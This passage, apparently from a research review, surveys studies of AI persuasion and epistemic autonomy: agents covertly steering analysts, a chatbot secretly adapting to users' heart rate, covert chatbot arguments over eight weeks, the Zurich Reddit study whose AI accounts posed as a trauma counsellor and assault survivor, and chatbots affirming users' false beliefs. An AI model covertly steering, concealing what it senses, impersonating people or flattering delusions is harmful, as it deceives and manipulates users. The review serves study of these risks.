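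The economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result classic subconscious manipulation, according to 凤凰网. "Subconscious" is misleading, since the analysts could read all the agent's arguments. "Manipulation" is easier to defend, because the assignment behind the advice was hidden, as it was with the assistant that secretly promoted one broadband contract. That is enough under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition if the advice succeeds. Unlike in the broadband case, nobody in the trial cared which option won. Accounts that require a concealed aim or indifference to a person's reasons fit less well, because the agent had to argue honestly and give way to clear evidence.

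### A chatbot that reads the body

Some influence relies on hidden information about the person instead of a hidden preference for one answer. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to signals from people's bodies. The 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. They each chose four everyday topics on which they had a clear opinion, then spent six to eight minutes per topic talking to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued the opposite.

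1. In one of the first two conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. Its instructions told it to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals.
2. In the other conversation, it received neither the data nor those instructions. The order varied between participants, who knew nothing about the sensing.
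3. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupils.
4. They had two more conversations, one with sensing and one without, though they had no indication which was which.

Before the announcement, participants rated the sensing chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Across all four conversations, participants shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale in conversations with sensing than in those without (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

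The main experiment always paired sensing with instructions to adapt, so it could not separate their effects on persuasion or show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. In a preliminary test, judges recognised adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of their judgments when the chatbot had both the signals and an instruction to use them, in 15.1% when it had only the instruction and in 2.8% when it had only the signals. Both therefore affected what the chatbot wrote. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but someone else's heartbeat. If it still persuaded people equally well, sensing their own heartbeats would not have made it more persuasive.

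The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the ordinary chatbot's. Perhaps participants simply found plain statements more persuasive.

After the announcement, persuasiveness ratings fell and the sensing chatbot's advantage shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was not statistically significant. The study found no corresponding drop in attitude shifts, but with 24 people it could easily have missed one. The announcement always came halfway through, so the fall in ratings could also be due to the order of the conversations. The announcement is still a likely cause, because ratings dropped abruptly at that point instead of declining steadily.

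People knew about the sensors but could not follow what the chatbot did with the signals. One participant knew that it was using them but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Researchers could measure sensitivity properly by asking after each of the last two conversations whether the chatbot had been using the signals, then counting correct detections and false alarms.

### What people missed

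In all three sets of experiments, people could see or hear the words that influenced them. They missed different things about those words.

| Experiment | In plain view | Hidden | Awareness of the effect | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Suggested phrases | Their deliberate slant | Most denied any influence | The attitude shift was no smaller |
| Analysts | The agent's arguments | The coin flips and the instruction to argue one side | 52% called the recommendation more their own; few mentioned the agent | Not tested |
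| Bodily signals | The chatbot's opposing arguments | The signals it received | People rated the sensing chatbot as more persuasive | Lower ratings, but no clear change in attitude shifts |

The participants in the sensing study knew that the chatbot disagreed with them, and their ratings suggest that they noticed when it argued well, but they did not know that it had information about their bodies. The autocomplete users had less reason to be on guard, because a tool for finishing sentences does not appear to be arguing with its user.

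The ways of detecting influence also differ. Wei and colleagues recommend logging which signals the chatbot received and which instructions were active, since the conversation alone shows neither. An analyst could write down her own preference before consulting the agent, then ask it for the best case against its advice.

Comparing notes with colleagues would have been a good way to detect the steering in the trial, because different analysts' agents argued for different options. It might not work with ordinary agents. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned opinions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents that were given a prior belief, but not told to promote it, tended to select final analyses that agreed with it. Colleagues who all use the same model may therefore find that their analyses agree and mistake this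 for independent confirmation.

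## Field studies of covert persuasion and long exposure to tailored information

Most experiments with AI assistants last about an hour or less, and the researchers choose the subject. At home, people use chatbots for months and talk about whatever they like. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to those conditions. For eight weeks, each of 3,160 people used one of the following, chosen at random:

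- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation that openly tried to change the person's view.

The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

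If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin. Even without the adjustment, the covert effect would be unlikely to exceed 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the open conversation's effect.

### Stealth or scarce exposure

It would be a mistake to conclude that covert arguments are ten times weaker than open ones. Everyone who had the open conversation heard the arguments, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up the policy. A user who asked only about recipes and spreadsheets heard no covert arguments. If only people who heard the arguments changed their views, then

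average effect = share who heard the arguments × average effect on those people

The gap between the covert effect (0.034) and the open conversation's (0.36) could reflect how few users raised the policy and so heard the covert arguments. If only about 9% did (0.034 ÷ 0.36), the effect on those users would match the open conversation's. If half did, the effect on them would be 0.068, about a fifth of the open conversation's. If everyone did, the covert arguments were about a tenth as effective.

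Scarce exposure probably explains much of this, because people mostly use chatbots for other things. Software development alone accounts for about 40% of use in the Claude conversations that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses. But eight weeks is long enough for even an unusual topic to come up once or twice. Timing may also have contributed, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect may have had less time to fade before the final questions.

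A fourth group, whose chatbot would argue openly but only when the policy came up, could separate the two explanations. Any difference between this group and the covert group would be due to stealth, and any difference between it and the group with the assigned conversation would be due mainly to exposure. Some users of the ordinary chatbot presumably raised the policy too, so an easier check would be to use the chat records to compare them with users who raised it with the covert chatbot.

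Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That holds whether or not stealth weakened the arguments. A covert chatbot could bring up the policy itself, but users would soon wonder why it mentioned taxation when they had asked for a recipe. Concealment therefore limited the persuader's opportunities to speak, whereas in the bookshop experiment it kept the seller from using some of its best sales talk.

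An effect of one percentage point could still decide a close election if a chatbot had enough users. But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so across a population some of the changes would cancel out. A company promoting one side could convert only the users who didn't already agree with it. If they made up half its users, a one-point shift among them would be half a point overall.

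### Open persuasion by AI

AI is very persuasive when people do argue about politics with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared how well AI models and people persuaded participants in typed conversations about ten British policies. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

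| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had picked the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, and they could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

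AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut checkable factual claims from an average of about 37 per conversation to 12.

The persuader in these conversations argued openly for a position, but nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants to guess, because the question might have affected their later conversations. The experiment therefore cannot show how much AI would have persuaded people who knew they were talking to a machine.

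The effects also faded. At follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of an AI conversation's initial effect remained after one month. One conversation in spring would therefore have little effect on an autumn election. Regular conversations might have more, but these follow-ups did not test that.

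### Why so little of it appears outside studies

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots outperform standard campaign advertisements. Campaigns and foreign governments have had access to such chatbots for some time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of effects on the American midterm elections of November 2026 or on foreign influence operations.

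According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed many votes late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more.

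The advertising figures are weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement made with AI does not converse with its audience. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation shifted opinion 41% to 52% more than a static message written by the same model. Polling errors can also have many causes, and a four-point error could easily hide a much smaller persuasive effect in the opposite direction.

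The texting figures are more useful. At those rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 people gets 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. If one long conversation in ten changed a vote, which would be a high rate, the campaign would gain 17 to 34 votes, too few to detect in an election result. So even a chatbot as persuasive as the experiments suggest would gain the campaign very few votes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

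Tadepalli's other example is OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its products. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and several campaigns of this kind used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. This is good evidence that many operations fail. But the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so it could have left out a successful covert operation that no one noticed, though that possibility is not evidence that such operations exist.

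People on both sides of this dispute agree that the main obstacle is getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers this harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to get 14 minutes of attention from people who aren't being paid.

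The disagreement is about whether this obstacle will last. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, so the owner of a popular chatbot does not have to text strangers to get their attention. Kalla's experiment is the closest test of that situation, and the remaining obstacle there was what the conversations were about.

### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They give an award called a delta to comments that change their minds. Because posters choose the subject and ask for arguments, a persuader doesn't have to get their attention or bring the subject up. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there, 1,783 in total according to The Decoder.

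According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers' draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human comments, measured by these awards. About 3% of human comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of AI comments written without information about the poster and 18% of those tailored to the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, which another AI system had guessed from the poster's earlier messages. Tailoring therefore added almost nothing, which agrees with Simon's report of a much larger experiment in which personalised arguments did little better than others.

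The comparison with humans has several weaknesses. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. Every AI comment was a serious attempt to win a delta, while people on the forum also write jokes and quick questions. Some of the persuasion may also have come from false testimony. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who gave a delta to the supposed counsellor may have been persuaded more by the claimed profession than by the argument.

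The draft also states that users never expressed concern that AI might have written the comments, according to Mein-MMO's *An experiment on Reddit shows how AI can manipulate people*. But the forum's rules tell members not to accuse one another of using AI, so even users with strong suspicions had reason to stay silent. The researchers did not ask users about their suspicions privately, and they had no count of how often users suspected comments that humans had written. A detection rate of zero under these conditions is weak evidence of how well users could tell AI comments from human ones.

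The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and told members about it in April 2025. They called it wrong and unauthorised. The researchers replied that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

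The researchers' concern about realism was reasonable, because someone who has agreed to a study of persuasion may be on guard. But people can consent to a study without learning exactly what it tests. Participants in Kalla's experiment, for example, had at least signed up to use an experimental chatbot. The Reddit users had agreed to nothing, and some may have confided in a trauma counsellor who did not exist. Checking the text for harmful content could not remove that deception, because the harm came from readers' false belief about who had written it.

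### Distortion without a persuader

A chatbot can also mislead people when nobody has told it to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* uses AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, so that researchers don't have to read private messages. One category, "reality distortion potential", covers conversations that could leave the user with less accurate beliefs about the world, for example because the chatbot agrees that the user's neighbours are plotting against them.

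Severe cases made up about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. About 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the distortion had occurred, such as the user adopting the false belief.

Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Ratings remained favourable even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. The figures cover only users who chose to rate a conversation, and satisfied users may be more willing to do so. Still, a company that trained its chatbot to earn good ratings could make the problem worse without intending to mislead anyone.

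These records lack a control group, so they do not show how many users would have held the same false beliefs anyway. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence on that point. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. Compared with people who heard the case against the conspiracy, those who heard the case for it rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the effect on belief.

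### Worse bargains that seemed fair

People can lose money through influence that doesn't change their own opinions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the company let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. The agents negotiated over real snowboards, books and ping-pong balls without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know that the models differed. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and participants exchanged the goods after it ended.

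For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the owner and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and buyer both times.

The participants rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the results of the Opus run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

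This happened even though Anthropic showed participants the results of all four runs before they answered. Comparing the runs was hard because a person's purchases and sales differed in many ways from one to the next, and getting a lamp she wanted could matter more to her than three dollars. The fairness question was also a poor way to detect a disadvantage, because $38 may be a fair price for a broken bicycle. To find out whether people can tell a weak negotiator from a strong one, researchers would have to ask them directly.

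The owners in Project Deal failed to perceive how good their own representatives were, although nobody deceived them about the goods or tried to change their minds. A customer whose shopping agent is weaker than the seller's would be in the same position, and might never learn that a stronger agent would have got a better price.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Social media feeds and chatbots with memory supply tailored information every day, often for years. Omissions are especially hard to notice because nothing in a feed shows which posts were left out.

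C. Thi Nguyen's "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles" (2020) separates two problems that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear some relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Someone whose friends all vote the same way may never come across a good argument for the other party. In an echo chamber, people may often hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them, and assume that outsiders are dishonest or corrupt.

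Exposure to the missing arguments can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Suppose the leader of a movement tells followers that newspapers will soon attack him with lies. If a newspaper then publishes an accurate investigation, his prediction seems to have come true and the followers trust him more. Nguyen argues that people in this position can reason quite well from their beliefs about whom to trust, and that they need a reason to trust an outsider before the outsider's evidence can help. His example is Derek Black, raised as a white nationalist, who began to leave the movement after a Jewish fellow student offered friendship and regular invitations to dinner.

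An experiment that adds opposing posts to a feed therefore tests for a bubble. If opinions don't change, there may have been no bubble, the posts may have reached people in an echo chamber, or people may have already heard the arguments and rejected them for good reasons.

Chatbots can also create information bubbles, because a chatbot with memory can give two people different answers to the same question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes a test of this in which 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated the partisan slant of every answer. The questions were repeated because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, and only a difference larger than that ordinary variation is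 evidence of tailoring. A user could try the same comparison at home in a few minutes, though it would reveal only a slant in the answers, not whether the slant had changed anyone's vote.

### Changing the feed

Before the 2020 American presidential election, academics and Meta randomly assigned changes to the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of people who had agreed to take part. The changes lasted three months.

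Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the feed that an algorithm arranges for each user with one that showed the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change significantly. In another experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. A third experiment removed reshared posts. Polarisation did not change, but people knew less about recent news, because much of it had reached them through those posts.

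These are large, careful experiments, and they count against the idea that feeds are a powerful hidden cause of polarisation. But most participants had used the algorithm for years before the researchers switched it off, and the people they knew were still using it. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election. These measures changed the ordinary feed used for comparison, which may have made the algorithm look less harmful than it usually is.

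An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why switching an algorithm off may reveal so little. In "The political effects of X's feed algorithm" (2026), Germain Gauthier and three colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some opinions in a conservative direction, for instance on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

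The accounts people followed help to explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news organisations. Some users began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so these users continued to see posts from activists the algorithm had introduced. By then, the accounts they followed would have looked like their own choices.

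This bears more directly on epistemic autonomy than a change in any single opinion, because it changed whom people relied on. It does not show that their new sources were worse. That would depend on how accurate the activists were compared with the news organisations they displaced.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) worked without X's cooperation by writing a browser extension that found posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic principles, and moved them up or down the feed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people used it for ten days. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The effect is small, but the extension changed only a small part of the feed.

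The evidence from YouTube videos is closer to the Facebook results. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site with real videos and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. Across four experiments, the slanted recommendations had only limited effects on policy opinions. The viewing sessions were short, so the experiments cannot rule out that the effects build up over months.

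| Experiment | Opinions and feelings | Whom people follow | Knowledge and false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: newest posts first | No significant change in polarisation | – | No significant change in political knowledge |
| Facebook: fewer like-minded sources | No measurable change | – | No measurable change in belief in false claims |
| Facebook: no reshared posts | No significant change | – | Less knowledge of recent news |
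| X: algorithm switched on | Some opinions became more conservative | More conservative activists | – |
| X: hostile posts moved up or down | About two points colder or warmer towards the other party | – | – |
| YouTube imitation: slanted recommendations | Limited effects | – | – |

A dash means that the main results do not cover that outcome. Political knowledge and belief in false claims come closest to measuring whether people can judge sources, but neither measures it directly. For example, someone can know little about this week's news and still be good at telling a careful reporter from a careless one.

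Researchers could measure that ability by having people use different feeds for months, then showing them a mix of accurate and inaccurate reports from unfamiliar outlets and calculating their sensitivity and response bias. People in an epistemic bubble might judge the reports normally once they saw them. An echo chamber would make people reject reports from outsiders whether or not the reports were accurate, and accept too many from their own side.

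Hackenburg and colleagues have some evidence on the same ability after a single conversation. They checked the persuaders' factual claims and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' answers had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false (r = 0.05). Their feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

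## Surveys and experiments on trust in received information

Listeners who can't tell honest advisers from steered ones can reasonably trust all of them a little less. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much less.

### How far to lower one's trust

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 50% chance that a heat pump would cut her heating bill, and she asks an adviser. Honest advisers are right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. If an honest one says yes, the probability that the pump would save her money becomes

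(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

She then learns that a manufacturer secretly pays 30% of advisers to say yes to everybody, and she cannot tell which ones. Her chance of hearing yes now depends on the truth as follows:

if the pump would save money: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93

if it would not: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37

Because the two possibilities were equally likely at first, her belief after a yes should be 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.37), or about 72%. For any share *s* of paid advisers, it should be (0.9 + 0.1*s*) ÷ (1 + *s*).

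| Share of paid advisers | Belief after a yes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

The honest advisers are as accurate as before, but their yes now raises her belief to 72% instead of 90%. The paid advisers gain credibility, because their yes would leave her belief at 50% if she could identify them. An honest adviser therefore has a reason to pay for proof of his independence, such as an audit of his accounts.

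If every adviser were paid, a yes would be no evidence for or against the pump, because paid advisers say yes whether or not it would save money. A no should still lower her belief to 10%, because only an honest adviser would give one. So a suspicious listener should consider which way an adviser might be steering her and discount only advice that points in that direction.

Second opinions restore much of the lost trust. Two independent advisers who both say yes should raise her belief to 86%, and three should raise it to 94%. But if the manufacturer pays either all three or none of them, three yeses should raise it only to 73%. It also helps if she can sometimes spot paid advisers. Suppose she suspects 70% of the paid ones and 30% of the honest ones, whatever the truth about the pump. A yes from someone she does not suspect should then raise her belief to 79%.

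The hard part in real life is estimating the share of steered sources. If alarming reports led the homeowner to estimate that share at 60% when it was 30%, she would stop at 60% belief instead of 72%. Exaggerating the prevalence of manipulation also does harm, because it leads people to trust honest sources too little.

### Doubting all testimony

People can have good reason to believe what they are told even though any source might be steered and a well-steered source looks just like an honest one. How confident they should be depends on the share of sources that are steered. If it is 1%, the homeowner should still be 89% confident.

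A more careful sceptic would ask where the 1% came from. The homeowner probably got it from journalists or regulators, and someone might be influencing them too. This objection is harder to answer, but people can check some testimony for themselves. They can see whether a train arrives when the timetable says it will, or whether the plumber a neighbour recommended fixes a dripping tap. Such checks give people a rough idea of how often others mislead them about everyday matters. They help less with distant wars or the long-term effects of a medicine, where the best available check is often whether sources with conflicting interests agree.

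Rejecting testimony would not protect the homeowner from hidden influence, because she would have to rely on her own memory and judgment. The students who changed their minds about busing misremembered their earlier opinions, and most of the people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete tool denied that it had influenced them. If the possibility of undetected influence disqualified a source, it would also disqualify the doubter's own reasoning, including the reasoning that led to the doubt. Most of what the homeowner knows about hidden influence also came from other people. Zagzebski argues that anyone who trusts their own faculties has a similar basic reason to trust other people's.

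A manipulator may want people to doubt everything. For example, a government that has fired on a crowd does not need the public to believe its account if it can persuade them that no photograph proves anything.

### Uncertainty after a deepfake

A deepfake is a video, image or recording that AI has fabricated or altered to show something that never happened. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Chadwick, 2020) describes an experiment in which Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari tested the effects of a deepfake that BuzzFeed had made as a public warning. In it, Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump a rude name. Halfway through, the video shows that comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice and that software has matched Obama's face to his.

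The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 people in Britain to watch the full video, its first 26 seconds or a four-second clip of the insult. Neither short version included the reveal. Everyone then answered a question about whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

| Version | "Yes" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Four seconds | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

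The versions without the reveal did not deceive more people, but they left more people unsure. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a scale with four possible answers. The short versions raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points, so the estimated effect on trust through uncertainty is

0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015 points

This effect is statistically significant but tiny, and the short versions had no detectable effect on trust by any other route. The researchers randomly assigned which video people watched, but not whether they felt uncertain. They adjusted for people's earlier trust in news on social media, but unsure people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Everyone watched a video, so the experiment can compare a deepfake with an explained deepfake, but not with watching no video.

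"Don't know" was a sensible answer for someone who had just watched four seconds of video from an unknown source, and nobody can be certain what Obama has said in private. The experiment therefore shows that people became more uncertain, but not necessarily less able to judge.

Chadwick and Vaccari summarised the study for the *Washington Post*. The paper's editors changed the headline just before publication, and Chadwick says the new one somewhat misrepresented the findings.

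### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught doing wrong can call the evidence fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether politicians can benefit in this way.

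Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals, in which a politician no longer in office had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement that called the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

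Against written reports, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of readers who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either statement. Schiff and colleagues had expected the attack on opponents to appeal mainly to the politician's own side. It raised support most there, by 0.28 standard deviations, but also raised it by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

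The claims mostly failed against video. Two experiments tested both versions on filmed scandals, and only one of the four comparisons showed a gain. That gain came from the attack on opponents, in the experiment run in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. Only 8% of participants in that experiment had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first, although the two samples came from different survey companies. Wording may also partly explain the difference between text and video. A politician facing a video had to allege that somebody had fabricated it, whereas one facing a written report only had to say that the story was untrue.

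Video may offer less protection now. The last of these experiments took place in the month ChatGPT came out, before most people could make a convincing fake video.

The evidence that the claims worked by changing what people believed is weaker. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal, but their questions were vague about which story they referred to. A fourth measured whether participants thought the politician had really said the offensive words. Of those who saw no response, 44% thought so, compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that each read one of the statements.

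A guilty politician and an innocent one would both call the story fake, so the claim is weak evidence of innocence. It may still suggest innocence more than silence does, because an innocent politician would probably speak up. Some of the drop in belief could therefore be reasonable, even though the politicians in these experiments were guilty.

The remaining experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty, in which the politician claims the story is misinformation, with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal won 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It did not do significantly better than the plain denial, so the experiment does not show that fear of fakes has made lying more effective. Politicians may always have gained about as much from a plain denial. In further work, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate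 the gain.

They also expected false claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, though an apology confirms that the journalists were right and may have raised trust. The experiments exposed people to only one false claim, so they can't show what happens to people who hear such claims every week for years.

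### Warnings that lower belief in true claims

Warnings about misinformation can also lower trust. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both false and true headlines.

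Researchers later tested this spillover with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, advice on judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated, on a four-point scale, the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones that the researchers had made up. The American results, in points on that scale, were as follows:

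| What people saw | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Coverage adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

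The value of these messages depends on how many false claims people meet. Suppose that a point of misplaced belief and a point of misplaced doubt do equal harm. The fact-checks that stressed who made the claim then do more good than harm only if false claims make up more than

0.106 ÷ (0.352 + 0.106) ≈ 23%

of what people read. For plain news coverage of misinformation, the break-even point is about 47%. Most people's news contains far less falsehood than that. But some false beliefs are much more harmful than others, so a fact-check of a dangerous medical claim could be worth a little extra doubt elsewhere.

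The results were worse in Poland, where five of the six kinds of message reduced belief in at least one of the two sets of statements, but only the fact-checks clearly reduced belief in false ones. In Hong Kong, no message had a significant effect, possibly because the participants were younger. In a follow-up survey in the United States, all the effects had disappeared within a week, so the spillover is less worrying, but the benefits did not last either. Few of the messages changed how much people said they trusted journalists, scientists or other institutions. People can therefore become more doubtful about particular statements without any change in the trust they report.

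### Training: better judgment or more suspicion

Some psychologists try to prepare people for misinformation by showing them weakened examples of it, a method they call inoculation. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players spread misinformation and win followers by using six techniques, such as impersonating others, using emotional language and inventing conspiracies. Early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, but a general suspicion of headlines would also lower these ratings.

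Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated headlines on a scale, so the researchers could set the cut-off between "true" and "false" at each point on the scale and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The resulting curve measures sensitivity regardless of where each person's own cut-off lies. When the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games did not improve sensitivity, and players just rated all the news as less true.

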